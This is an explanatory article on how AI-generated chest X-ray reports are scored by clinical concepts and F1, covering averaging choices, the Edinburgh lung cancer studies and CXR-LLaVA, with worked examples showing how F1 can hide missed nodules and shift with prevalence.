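# Scoring generated chest X-ray reports by clinical concepts, and what the F1 measure leaves out

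## How a generated chest X-ray report is scored by its clinical concepts

A radiologist normally writes a short text report on each chest X-ray. A report generator is an AI system that writes this report from the X-ray, and concept-based scoring measures how well it does so. Researchers compare the generated report with the radiologist's report on the same X-ray, called the reference report, which they treat as correct. They list the clinical concepts that each report affirms, such as a nodule (a small round spot in the lung), a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or an enlarged heart. They then count the matches and combine the counts into a score between 0 and 1 called F1.

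### The reports and the collection they come from

Most of the content of a radiologist's report is in the findings section, which describes what the image shows, and the impression, which is a short summary of what matters most right now. Much of the text describes what is absent. Radiologists write "no pneumothorax" (no air has leaked into the space around the lung) because a pneumothorax was one of the things the referring doctor was worried about. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, automatically labelled more than 220,000 studies and found pneumothorax affirmed in 4.1% of them and negated in 18.6%. They took the labels from the impression wherever a report had one, so that count misses negations that appear only in the findings section. But radiologists rarely write that there is no nodule. "Lung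 lesion", the label that includes nodules and masses, was affirmed in 2.7% of studies and negated in 0.4%.

In most current report generators, an image encoder turns the X-ray into numerical features and a language model writes text from them. These systems are meant to reduce radiologists' workload. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) cites an 85% rise in diagnostic imaging among older Americans on Medicare between 2003 and 2016, while the number of practising radiologists grew by 13%. A decent draft for a radiologist to correct would save time if it could be trusted.

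Early researchers scored generated reports with measures from machine translation and text summarisation. BLEU counts the short runs of words, usually one to four words long, that the generated report shares with the reference, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. But one small word can reverse a diagnosis. In *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2019) pointed out that where the reference has "no pleural effusion", these measures score "mild pleural effusion" higher than unrelated text or an empty string. In *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020) built one fixed report from common "normal" sentences and returned it for every X-ray in a small public collection, IU X-ray. It scored 0.289 on BLEU and 0.357 on ROUGE-L, against 0.310 and 0.380 for the best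 published system. In one case the fixed report described a normal heart and clear lungs where the radiologist had described an enlarged heart and overexpanded lungs, and it still scored 0.56 and 0.676. About 76% of the sentences in that collection describe no abnormality, so a system that always writes "normal" gets most of the words right. Word matching also penalises correct paraphrases, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *RadEval*. Researchers still publish BLEU and ROUGE-L, but these can rank systems differently from measures of clinical content. When Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the report generator ARIVE against six others in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, ARIVE came first on every measure of clinical content but on no measure of word overlap.

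Nearly all of this research relies on one collection of X-rays and reports, MIMIC-CXR. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients, taken at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. A study is one examination, often with a frontal and a side view, and it has one report. The collection is free, but users must register with PhysioNet, the repository that hosts it, complete training in research on human subjects and sign a data use agreement.

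Some features of MIMIC-CXR affect every score computed on it. All the patients had at least one chest X-ray in the emergency department of a single hospital. The radiologists wrote their reports during routine care and could see the reason for the examination and earlier images, which a report generator may not have. The official test set's 3,269 studies come from only 293 patients, so it is less varied than its size suggests. Because its makers wanted enough examples of every abnormality, 89% of these studies have a finding, compared with 77% of the training set.

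### From two texts to four counts

Scoring takes four steps: choose a concept list, extract the concepts from both reports, compare them, and summarise the comparison in a number.

The most widely used list has 14 entries. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, had a radiologist go through 1,000 reports from Stanford Hospital to see what a program could feasibly extract. They then settled on 14 labels according to how often each turned up and how much it mattered clinically, following a standard glossary of chest imaging terms where they could. Twelve are abnormalities:

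- in the lung: lung lesion, lung opacity, oedema, consolidation, pneumonia and atelectasis (partial collapse)
- around the lung: pneumothorax, pleural effusion and other pleural abnormalities
- elsewhere: enlarged heart, enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it) and fracture

The remaining two are "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, and "no finding". Many studies also publish a score on just five of the 14: atelectasis, enlarged heart, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. Nodules are not among those five, so a report generator could miss every nodule in the test set without changing its five-concept score.

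Some papers use longer lists of concepts. In *Ran Score*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) extracted disease terms from 3,000 MIMIC-CXR reports and grouped them by anatomy and appearance into 21 concepts. The additions include calcification and a joint label for cavities and cysts. Huang and colleagues score ARIVE on lists of 5, 14 and 55 concepts.

A program called the extractor assigns each listed concept a label for the whole report. Irvin and colleagues built one that uses rules. It searches the text for phrases that radiologists had collected for each concept, classifies every mention as positive, negative or uncertain by the grammar around it, and then combines the mentions. A single positive mention makes the concept positive, and a concept that is never mentioned stays blank. In a sample report, "old right rib fractures" makes fracture positive, "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax"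 makes both of those negative, and a lung pattern that could come from an infection makes pneumonia uncertain. Newer extractors use language models. CheXbert, a neural network, assigns the same 14 labels, and Zhang and colleagues wrote detailed prompts for Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model that anyone can download. All of these extractors make mistakes, more often on some concepts than on others.

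F1 needs a yes or a no, so the four possible labels have to be reduced to two. Negative and blank usually both become "not affirmed", so a generated report with the sentence "no pneumothorax" is scored the same on that concept as one that doesn't mention pneumothorax. Liu and colleagues, who used extracted labels as a reward for training a report generator, defended this by arguing that every disease on the list is rare, so a patient whose report doesn't mention a disease almost certainly doesn't have it. Uncertain mentions are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues treated them as equally likely to be positive or negative, while Zhang and colleagues told their model to answer only present or absent.

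The scorer runs the same extractor on the generated and reference reports, then compares their labels concept by concept. Each comparison has one of four outcomes.

| | Reference report affirms the concept | Reference report does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Generated report affirms it** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Generated report does not** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

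A false negative is a finding that the generated report misses, and a false positive is one that it adds. Zhang and colleagues compared 3,000 pairs of reports on 21 concepts, which gives 63,000 outcomes for each report generator they tested. "True" here means only that the generated report agrees with the radiologist's report, and the radiologist may be wrong or may have known something that the image does not show. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists label the same studies once from the image and once from the report. The choice of labels changed which image classifiers ranked highest.

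### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of concepts affirmed in the generated report that the reference report also affirms. Recall is the share of concepts affirmed in the reference report that the generated report also affirms. F1 is their harmonic mean.

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

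The last form comes from substituting the counts into the one before it, and it is the easiest to work with. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) point out two properties in *F\*: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*. The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two values, so a system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 gets 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. The formula also omits true negatives.

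F1 leaves out true negatives, and for chest X-rays there is a good reason to do so. Most concepts are absent from most reports, so a measure that credits true negatives gives a high score even to a system that finds nothing. Accuracy, the share of all comparisons that are correct, is such a measure. The fixed "normal" report that Pino and colleagues built had an accuracy of 0.915 over the 14 concepts, while the real report generator of Liu and colleagues had 0.916. The fixed report's F1 is zero for every abnormality because it never has a true positive. The drawback is that F1 gives a report generator no credit for correctly ruling out a pneumothorax, and Hand and colleagues themselves name medical diagnosis as a field where getting both positives and negatives right can be important.

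A made-up example shows which differences between reports the score can and cannot capture. A radiologist finds a nodule and a pleural effusion on an X-ray, with no pneumothorax and a heart of normal size. Two report generators each write a report on the same X-ray.

| Concept | Reference report | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | present | missed (FN) | present (TP) |
| Pleural effusion | present | present (TP) | missed (FN) |
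| Pneumothorax | absent | absent (TN) | absent (TN) |
| Enlarged heart | absent | invented (FP) | invented (FP) |

Each report has one true positive, one false positive and one false negative, so both have a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. But only report A misses the nodule, which may be an early lung cancer. Although an effusion can also be serious, few clinicians would call the two reports equally good. F1 depends on how many findings are missed, regardless of which ones they are, so the average over thousands of reports can be fairly high even when many nodules are missed.

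The choice of list can make this problem worse. The five-concept list leaves out the nodule, which changes both scores. Report A, which misses the possible cancer, now has one true positive, one false positive and no false negatives, for an F1 of 0.67. Report B has no true positives left and scores 0.

### Averaging over concepts

A single F1 for many reports and many concepts can be calculated in more than one way. The micro-average adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all concepts and applies the formula once, so common concepts dominate. The macro-average applies the formula to each concept separately and takes the unweighted mean, so a rare concept counts as much as a common one. Zhang and colleagues chose the macro-average as their main score because it responds more strongly when a report generator omits rare but important abnormalities.

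The difference is large in practice. These are scores that Huang and colleagues computed with CheXbert on the MIMIC-CXR test set for ARIVE and two of its competitors, MedGemma-1.5 (a medical model) and Qwen3.5 (a general one):

| | 14 concepts, micro | 14 concepts, macro | 5 concepts, micro | 5 concepts, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIVE | 0.603 | 0.437 | 0.652 | 0.555 |
| MedGemma-1.5 | 0.556 | 0.409 | 0.596 | 0.534 |
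| Qwen3.5 | 0.535 | 0.428 | 0.567 | 0.519 |

Scores for the same set of ARIVE reports range from 0.437 to 0.652. MedGemma-1.5 scores higher than Qwen3.5 on the 14-concept micro-average and lower on the macro-average, but their confidence intervals overlap on both.

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that even the name "macro F1" is used for two formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the individual concepts, as described above. The other averages precision and recall over the concepts, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two formulas can give scores that differ by as much as 0.5, and switching between them can change the order of systems. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) describes another variant, alongside micro and macro F1, which computes F1 for each report and averages over reports.

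The 14 studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed differed in the extractor, the length of the concept list and the type of average they used. Two published F1 values for chest X-ray reports are comparable only if all three match.

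## A radiologist's phrase list applied to lung cancer: the Edinburgh studies

A concept list can also cover a single disease. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024) made one for lung cancer in *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*. Rafferty and Rajan work at the University of Edinburgh, and Ramaesh works for NHS Lothian, the area's public health service. They mainly wanted to build a cancer classifier whose decisions a doctor could check. For comparison, they also scored reports from an existing report generator, CXR-LLaVA. The comparison takes up only a few sentences, but they gave one score for all the scans and another for the cancerous scans alone, and the two are far apart.

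### The phrases and the matching

A consultant radiologist read a random sample of 100 reports on cancerous and healthy scans and highlighted the phrases that would matter in a diagnosis by eye. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant phrases, leaving 24 for cancer and 4 for a healthy scan. At first they treated each of the 28 phrases as a separate concept, so "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities" were different findings. A consultant radiologist then sorted the phrases into six groups, based on features that medical students learn to look for on a chest X-ray. Three of the group names refer to anatomy: the hilum, where the airways and large blood vessels enter the lung; the parenchyma, which is the lung tissue; and the mediastinum, the space between the lungs.

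| Group | Phrases |
|---|---|
| Mass | mass, cavitary lesion, carcinoma, neoplasm, tumor, rounded opacity, lung cancer, apical opacity |
| Nodule | nodule, nodular density, nodular densities, nodular opacity, nodular opacities, nodular opacification |
| Irregular hilum | hilar mass, hilar opacity, hilar adenopathy, hilar lymphadenopathy, hilus enlarged, hilus fullness |
| Irregular lung parenchyma | pulmonary metastasis, carcinomatosis, metastatic disease |
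| Irregular mediastinum | lymphadenopathy |
| Unremarkable | normal, unremarkable, lungs clear, no evidence |

The extractor keeps the findings and impression sections, removes punctuation and unwanted words, and searches each sentence for the listed phrases, ignoring negated mentions. Rafferty and colleagues ran it on the reference reports and on CXR-LLaVA's reports, then calculated the proportion of concepts the two sets shared. They call this proportion accuracy, but they compare it with the share of reference concepts that their own system captured, so it makes most sense as a kind of recall, which does not penalize invented findings.

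A search for these phrases could misclassify some reports. Neither "focal opacity" nor "lesion" on its own matches any of the 24 cancer phrases, so a generated report could describe the right spot and get no credit. If the program matches "normal" and "no evidence" literally, a report that says "heart size is normal" or "no evidence of pneumothorax" counts as "unremarkable" even when the next sentence describes a mass. Rafferty and colleagues don't explain how they handled such sentences.

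Grouping the concepts greatly improved the results of their own system, a concept bottleneck model. In this model, a neural network scores each concept from the image, and a second model decides between "cancer" and "healthy" from those scores alone. With 28 concepts, the network's top-scoring concept captured 27.3% of the concepts in the reference reports, and its top five captured 74.9%. With six groups, the top-scoring group captured 97.1% on the same X-rays and reports. Some of the gain comes from no longer treating a plural as a separate finding, and some from having fewer options to choose between. Because a single guess can't capture two groups, the 97.1% also means either that hardly any reference report affirmed more than one group, or that one match was enough to count as a success.

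### CXR-LLaVA on healthy and cancerous scans

Lee, Youn and colleagues (2025), in *CXR-LLaVA*, describe a report generator that anyone can download. It joins Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to an image encoder that they trained from scratch on chest X-rays. To test it, Rafferty and colleagues took X-rays from MIMIC-CXR in the posterior-anterior view, in which the beam passes from back to front. Only 1,187 of these were labelled "Lung Lesion", which they treated as cancer. They added 1,187 randomly chosen scans labelled "No Finding".

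CXR-LLaVA captured 72.6% of the concepts in the reference reports across all 2,374 scans, but 48.3% in the cancerous half. Most of its reports on the cancerous scans were false negatives for cancer, and they tended to discuss pneumothorax or an enlarged heart instead. It did reasonably well with masses but did not pick up signs such as an irregular hilum.

If every report counts equally, the score on the healthy half follows from these two numbers. Call it h:

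(48.3 + h) / 2 = 72.6

h = 2 × 72.6 − 48.3 = 96.9

CXR-LLaVA captured nearly everything on the healthy scans, where "unremarkable" is usually the only concept to capture, and less than half on the cancerous ones. (If the researchers pooled the concepts of all reports instead, h would also depend on how many concepts each half contained.)

An overall score of 72.6% at least looks mediocre. With fewer cancers in the set it would look excellent. If 5% of the scans were cancerous and the system performed exactly as before on each kind, it would score

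0.05 × 48.3 + 0.95 × 96.9 ≈ 94.5

The same calculation works for other systems. Suppose one captures no concepts on cancerous scans and another captures all of them, while both match CXR-LLaVA on healthy scans.

| Share of cancerous scans in the set | Captures none on cancerous scans | CXR-LLaVA (48.3%) | Captures all on cancerous scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 72.6% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 92.1% | 94.5% | 97.1% |

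When 5% of cases are cancers, a system that misses every sign of cancer scores only five points lower than one that misses none. The share is lower still in MIMIC-CXR as a whole, where 2.7% of studies have an affirmed lung lesion. The 94.5% is not a forecast for a real clinic, because many patients without cancer have other abnormalities, and a report generator will miss some of those too.

In March 2025 Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan revised this paper and retitled it *Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection*. In the new version they named their system ClinicXAI and tested how well it withstands images altered to fool it. The new abstract omits the 72.6% and 48.3% figures, so both should be dated to the first version, March 2024. In that version, their system's best F1 for telling cancerous from healthy scans was 0.942, and it captured 97.1% of the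 concepts. In August 2025, in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, they reported an F1 of 0.891 and a concept accuracy of 100% for ClinicXAI, and did not comment on the differences from the earlier results.

### Seventeen concepts for six labels

XpertXAI, the main subject of the August 2025 paper, extends the same approach from lung cancer to six labels. A consultant radiologist again highlighted phrases in a sample of reports for each label, and the researchers' radiologist grouped the phrases by meaning, this time into 17 concepts.

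| Label | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Healthy | unremarkable |
| Lung cancer | mass, nodule, irregular hilum, adenopathy (swollen lymph nodes), irregular parenchyma |
| Pneumonia | pneumonitis, consolidation, infection, opacities |
| Pleural effusion | effusion, fluid, costophrenic angle (the corner between ribs and diaphragm), meniscus sign (the curved upper edge of the fluid) |
| Enlarged heart | enlarged heart |
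| Pneumothorax | absent lung markings, irregular diaphragm |

The method is attractive because the radiologist spent about 20 minutes on the list, and a program can then label any number of reports without further help from an expert. But the list is uneven. One pleural effusion can count as up to four concepts and an enlarged heart as only one, so a system that is good at effusions has an advantage in any pooled score. Rafferty and colleagues also write that their matching outperforms the CheXpert extractor because it accounts for negated mentions. They give no measurements to support this, and the CheXpert extractor also separates negated from positive mentions.

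The researchers reduced the number of healthy scans, which were by far the most numerous, leaving 35,893 pairs of X-ray and report. They set aside 3,590 of these pairs for testing and used them to compare CXR-LLaVA with XpertXAI and with XCBs, an earlier concept bottleneck model by other researchers. XCBs learns its own concepts from the wording of reports, without an expert's list. Neither XCBs nor XpertXAI writes reports, so the researchers took each model's highest-scoring concepts as its output and compared them with the reference report.

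The published F1 values do not match the published precision and recall. In this table, the third column of numbers is the harmonic mean of the first two, and the last is the published F1.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 from these two | F1 as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXR-LLaVA | 0.713 | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.658 |
| XCBs | 0.588 | 0.854 | 0.696 | 0.799 |
| XpertXAI | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.823 | 0.842 |

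Rafferty and colleagues do not explain the gap. Ordinary averaging can't account for it if they averaged all three measures the same way. If one concept has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, and another has the two values swapped, each has an F1 of 0.33, so their mean F1 is 0.33. But their mean precision and mean recall are both 0.6, and so is the harmonic mean of those two means. A mean of separate F1 scores can be lower than the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall, as it is here, but never higher. All three published values are higher. In another table in the same paper, on how well each system predicts the six labels, a standard image classifier has a precision of 0.555, a recall of 0.731 and an F1 of 0.740. F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall if all three come from the same calculation. The researchers probably averaged F1 differently from precision and recall,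 though a mistake is also possible.

The three systems rank in the same order either way, but the choice matters for CXR-LLaVA. When the model affirmed a concept, the radiologist's report agreed about seven times in ten, but the model missed 58% of the concepts that the radiologists had affirmed. A reader who saw only 0.658 might take its reports for a usable first draft, whereas an F1 of 0.527 at least suggests a problem.

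Rafferty and colleagues write that CXR-LLaVA's false negatives were frequent for cancer specifically, but neither figure measures this, and they don't report recall separately for the five cancer concepts, though they had in effect done so in 2024. The recall of 0.418 isn't comparable with the earlier 72.6% because the concept list was longer and the set covered four more conditions, so the drop isn't evidence that the report generator had got worse.

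### A radiologist's ratings of 60 X-rays

The researchers also asked a radiologist with more than ten years of experience to rate the clinical relevance of the output for 60 X-rays, 40 cancerous and 20 healthy. The possible scores were 0 (fully irrelevant), 1 (mostly irrelevant), 2 (mostly relevant) and 3 (fully relevant). Besides CXR-LLaVA, XCBs and XpertXAI, the radiologist rated three techniques that colour the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. These three techniques mostly scored 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs.

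CXR-LLaVA did fairly well on the healthy scans but often got low ratings on the cancerous ones, the same pattern as in the 2024 percentages. In comments that help explain the misses, the radiologist noted that the reports left out small nodules and masses at the hilum, mentioned unrelated conditions such as a curved spine, and sometimes contradicted themselves. CXR-LLaVA got 0 for a report that described a scan with a visible hilar mass as clear and also suggested a pneumothorax that wasn't there.

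XCBs had the opposite weakness. It often scored 2 or 3 on cancerous scans, sometimes with a false finding included, but it tended to report nonexistent abnormalities on healthy scans. XpertXAI got the top rating on every healthy scan and on most of the cancerous ones. The radiologist's only criticism was that it sometimes labelled a mass as a nodule, or the reverse.

That criticism shows a difference between the ratings and the concept score. Radiologists generally call a round spot in the lung a nodule if it is up to 3 cm wide and a mass if it is wider, so confusing the two is a mistake about size, and the patient will probably get a follow-up scan either way. The concept score counts this mistake as one false negative and one false positive, the same as missing a nodule and reporting a pleural effusion that isn't there.

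### Weak points in the comparison

Very few people produced the ratings and the concept lists. Rafferty and colleagues defend using a single expert as common practice in radiology AI research, and argue that bias is small because the phrases come from reports that other radiologists had already written. This is fair for the raw phrases, but one person still chose which of them matter and decided that "lymphadenopathy" belongs in a different group from "hilar lymphadenopathy". With one rater, there is also no way to know how often a second radiologist would have given a different rating. It would also have been hard to hide from the rater which system produced each output, since one produced paragraphs and another produced two words.

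XpertXAI has an advantage that has little to do with reading X-rays. The researchers trained it to predict the 17 concepts, and they used the same phrase search to label both the training reports and the test reports. CXR-LLaVA had no access to the phrase list. Lee and colleagues trained it partly on reports that GPT-4 had reworded, so it may use phrases that the Edinburgh list doesn't contain. XpertXAI's lead therefore reflects both better detection and a better fit to the list, and no one can separate the two using the published results.

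The number of concepts each system outputs also affects its scores. XpertXAI outputs two for every scan and XCBs outputs five, while CXR-LLaVA's free text can contain any number. If a reference report contains three concepts from the list, a system that outputs two can reach a recall of at most 0.67. A system that outputs five can reach a recall of 1, but its precision can't exceed 0.6. If the report contains only one concept from the list, precision can be at most 0.5 for the first system and 0.2 for the second. Always outputting five concepts may therefore explain some of XCBs' low precision.

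But the published figures don't quite fit this description. If XpertXAI names two concepts per scan with a precision of 0.772, it gets 1.54 right on average, and a recall of 0.882 then implies about 1.75 concepts in each reference report. The same calculation for XCBs, with five named concepts, implies about 3.44. Both systems were tested on the same 3,590 reports, so the two averages should match. Either the precision and recall are not based on simple pooled counts, or some of the concepts that XCBs named were not scored.

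The "Lung Lesion" label in these studies records only what the radiologist wrote. Nobody confirmed the diagnosis with a tissue sample, and many lung nodules are harmless scars or the remains of old infections. The 48.3% is therefore CXR-LLaVA's score on scans where a radiologist reported a lung lesion, and its score on proven cancers could be higher or lower. This distinction matters less for a patient than it might seem, because a doctor can only find out whether a nodule is harmless if someone reports it. The label also comes from the same text as the concepts, which makes it easier for the second stage of the Edinburgh systems to predict one from the other.

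A study with better-verified data found a similar result. Khovanova, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative accuracy study of multimodal LLMs, VLM and agent-based framework*, tested CXR-LLaVA in Moscow on X-rays from patients whose CT scans had confirmed either nodules or no abnormality. The model detected nodules on 3 of the 38 X-rays from patients who had them, a recall of 0.079, and correctly cleared 43 of the 45 normal ones. The study counted a detection only if the model answered yes to a direct question about nodules and also mentioned an opacity or consolidation elsewhere in its answer. That rule is strict, but a recall this low is hard to attribute to wording. Accuracy on this fairly balanced set was 55%, but the same detection and clearance rates would give 91% in a set where 5% of cases had nodules.

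The scans in the Edinburgh studies should, if anything, have been easy for CXR-LLaVA, because it had probably seen most of the 1,187 cancerous ones during training. Lee and colleagues had trained it on 193,513 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR, nearly nine in ten of those they used, along with the accompanying reports.

### CXR-LLaVA's own evaluation

The developers' own results look much better. Lee and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.81 over six findings on 3,000 MIMIC-CXR images kept out of training. On 3,689 images from the Indiana University collection (IU X-ray), the average was 0.56. They used the CheXpert extractor for both tests.

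| Finding | F1 on MIMIC-CXR | F1 on Indiana University images |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Oedema | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Consolidation | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Pneumonia | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Average as published | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Plain mean of the six | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The published averages are higher than the plain means, presumably because common findings weigh more in them. Lung lesions are missing because Lee and colleagues left out findings with too few positive or too few negative cases, which ruled out "lung lesion" in both collections and in a third set of 518 images from the makers of CheXpert. The average also depends on which findings are included. An earlier version, Lee, Youn and colleagues' *CXR-LLAVA* (2023), reported 0.62 over seven findings for the Indiana images.

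A less visible decision probably did more to raise the scores. Lee and colleagues counted a finding only where the extractor labeled it definitely positive or negative, and excluded cases where it was uncertain or not mentioned. A generated report is therefore not penalized for leaving a finding out. Suppose the radiologists report an effusion on 100 scans, and the generated reports affirm it on 40, deny it on 10 and don't mention it on 50. Under this rule only 50 cases count, and recall is 40/50, or 0.8. The Edinburgh researchers would count all 100 and get 0.4. The rule also helps explain why lung lesions dropped out, since reports seldom contain a definite negative for them.

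Lee and colleagues then asked three radiologists to judge whole reports. They chose 25 normal and 25 abnormal images from the Indiana collection and showed each one twice, in random order, once with the generated report and once with the reference report. The radiologists found CXR-LLaVA's reports acceptable, as written or after minor revision, in 109 of 150 ratings (72.7%), compared with 126 of 150 (84.0%) for the reference reports. They called 22% of the generated reports and 12% of the reference reports unacceptable.

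CXR-LLaVA dates from 2023 and reads images at only 512 by 512 pixels, which its developers suspect makes subtle lesions harder to detect. Newer report generators have their own results on lung lesions and shouldn't be judged by this model's, but the mix of normal and abnormal scans affects their scores too. The 72.7%, like the Edinburgh 72.6%, comes from a set in which half the images are normal. Lee and colleagues published the ratings for both halves together. If the radiologists accepted every generated report on a normal image, which would be 75 ratings, they accepted only 34 of the 75 for abnormal images, or 45%.

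## What the arithmetic of F1 hides

Several things affected the Edinburgh scores at once, including the mix of scans, the phrase list and the averaging. Made-up counts can show one weakness of F1 at a time.

Some of F1's weaknesses come from its original purpose. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace the measure to a 1979 textbook on document search by the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen. People searching for documents want to find the relevant ones without too many irrelevant ones, and don't care how many irrelevant documents the search rightly left out. Van Rijsbergen combined precision and recall into a measure of effectiveness, E, and F is 1 − E. Medicine has traditionally used sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of cases without a finding in which the system correctly doesn't report it. F1 spread to health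 research only recently, and Christen and colleagues found that papers in many fields use it without explaining why it suits their problem.

### Nine missed masses or forty-five

Suppose a test set contains 90 X-rays with a mass. One report generator overcalls, finding 81 of the masses but also reporting a mass on 81 X-rays that have none. Another undercalls, finding only 45 of the masses, with 5 false alarms.

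| | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcalling system | 81 | 9 | 81 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.643 |
| Undercalling system | 45 | 45 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.643 |

Swapping precision and recall doesn't change F1, so the two systems get the same score, although one misses five times as many possible cancers as the other.

The tie implies a rate of exchange between misses and false alarms. With N masses in the test set, TP + FN always equals N, so

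F1 = 2TP / (N + TP + FP)

FP = (2/F1 − 1) × TP − N

At an F1 of 0.643, the factor in front of TP is 2.11, so a system can raise 2.11 more false alarms for each additional mass it finds and keep the same score. The overcalling system finds 36 more masses than the undercalling one and raises 76 more false alarms, which matches that rate. Nobody chose this rate on medical grounds, and it changes with the score, from 4 at an F1 of 0.4 to 1.5 at an F1 of 0.8.

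Christen and colleagues derive the same relation and give an example with 300 positive cases among 1,000. A classifier with a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650 has an F1 of 0.769, and so does one with a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933, but the first misses 105 positive cases and the second misses 20. They also rewrite F1 as a weighted arithmetic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), in which the weight on recall is P / (P + R). That weight is 0.36 for the overcalling system described earlier and 0.64 for the undercalling system. They object that the importance of recall should depend on the problem, not on which system a researcher is testing.

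Averaging F1 over concepts doesn't remove the tie. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that macro F1 also ignores how the errors on each concept divide into misses and false alarms.

### Ten effusions make up for twelve masses

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, radiologists affirm 300 pleural effusions, 250 enlarged hearts and 20 masses. A report generator has a precision and a recall of 0.8 on all three findings, so it finds 16 of the masses and falsely reports 4 others. Pooled across the findings, its counts are 456 true positives, 114 false positives and 114 false negatives, which give a micro-averaged F1 of 0.800.

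Suppose an update leaves effusions and hearts as they were, but the system now finds only 4 masses, with 1 false alarm. The pooled counts become 444, 111 and 126:

F1 = 888 / (888 + 111 + 126) = 0.789

Recall for masses has fallen from 80% to 20%, but the score has dropped by only about 0.01. If the system never mentioned a mass, it would still score 0.786. If the updated system also found 10 more of the 300 effusions, the micro-average would return to exactly 0.800, completely hiding the 12 additional missed masses.

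The macro-average shows the problem more clearly, but less clearly as the list of concepts gets longer. In this table, every concept except mass has an F1 of 0.8.

| | 16 masses found | 4 masses found |
|---|---|---|
| Mass alone | 0.800 | 0.320 |
| Micro-average, 3 concepts | 0.800 | 0.789 |
| Macro-average, 3 concepts | 0.800 | 0.640 |
| Macro-average, 14 concepts | 0.800 | 0.766 |
| Macro-average, 55 concepts | 0.800 | 0.791 |

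The F1 for masses falls by 0.48, but the macro-average divides that fall by the number of concepts. A longer list of concepts describes a report in more detail but makes the average less sensitive to any one finding. With 55 concepts, the macro-average is hardly more sensitive to the fall than the micro-average.

The result also depends on which of the two formulas called "macro F1" a researcher uses. For the three concepts, the mean of the separate F1 scores is 0.640, while the harmonic mean of average precision (0.8) and average recall (0.6) is 0.686. Opitz and Burst recommend the first formula because the second favours systems with lopsided errors. In their extreme two-class example, a classifier scores 0.0196 by the first formula and 0.505 by the second.

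In *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, Powers (2015) objects to averaging F1. Recall is a share of the real positives and precision is a share of the predicted ones, so an average of either still has a meaning. F1 divides the true positives by the mean of those two totals, which doesn't describe any actual group of cases. He writes, "If we are talking F-measure, we don't know what we are talking about." That seems too harsh for a macro-average, which researchers mostly use to rank systems on the same cases, but a macro F1 of 0.64 still doesn't mean that the system got 64% of any group of cases right.

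### The same system scores 0.865 or 0.376

F1 also depends on how common a finding is. Take a report generator with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 for masses. Write s for sensitivity, c for specificity and π for prevalence. Then

F1 = 2πs / (π + πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

The system finds four masses in five and wrongly reports one on every twentieth X-ray without a mass. In 1,000 X-rays this gives:

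| Prevalence of masses | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 25 | 0.941 | 0.865 |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 45 | 0.640 | 0.711 |
| 2% | 16 | 4 | 49 | 0.246 | 0.376 |

The system reads each kind of X-ray equally well in every row. What changes is the number of X-rays without a mass, and with it the number of false alarms. To score 0.865 at a prevalence of 2%, the system would have to cut its false alarms from 49 to 1. An F1 from a set that researchers have rebalanced, as in Edinburgh, therefore can't be set beside an F1 from a hospital's ordinary stream of patients. (The overall Edinburgh percentage would have gone up with fewer cancers, because that phrase list also counted "unremarkable" as a concept to capture.)

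A high prevalence also raises the F1 of a system that reports a mass on every X-ray. Such a system has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). At a prevalence of 2%, its F1 is appropriately low, at 0.039. At 50%, it is 0.667, which is higher than the F1 of either the overcalling or the undercalling system.

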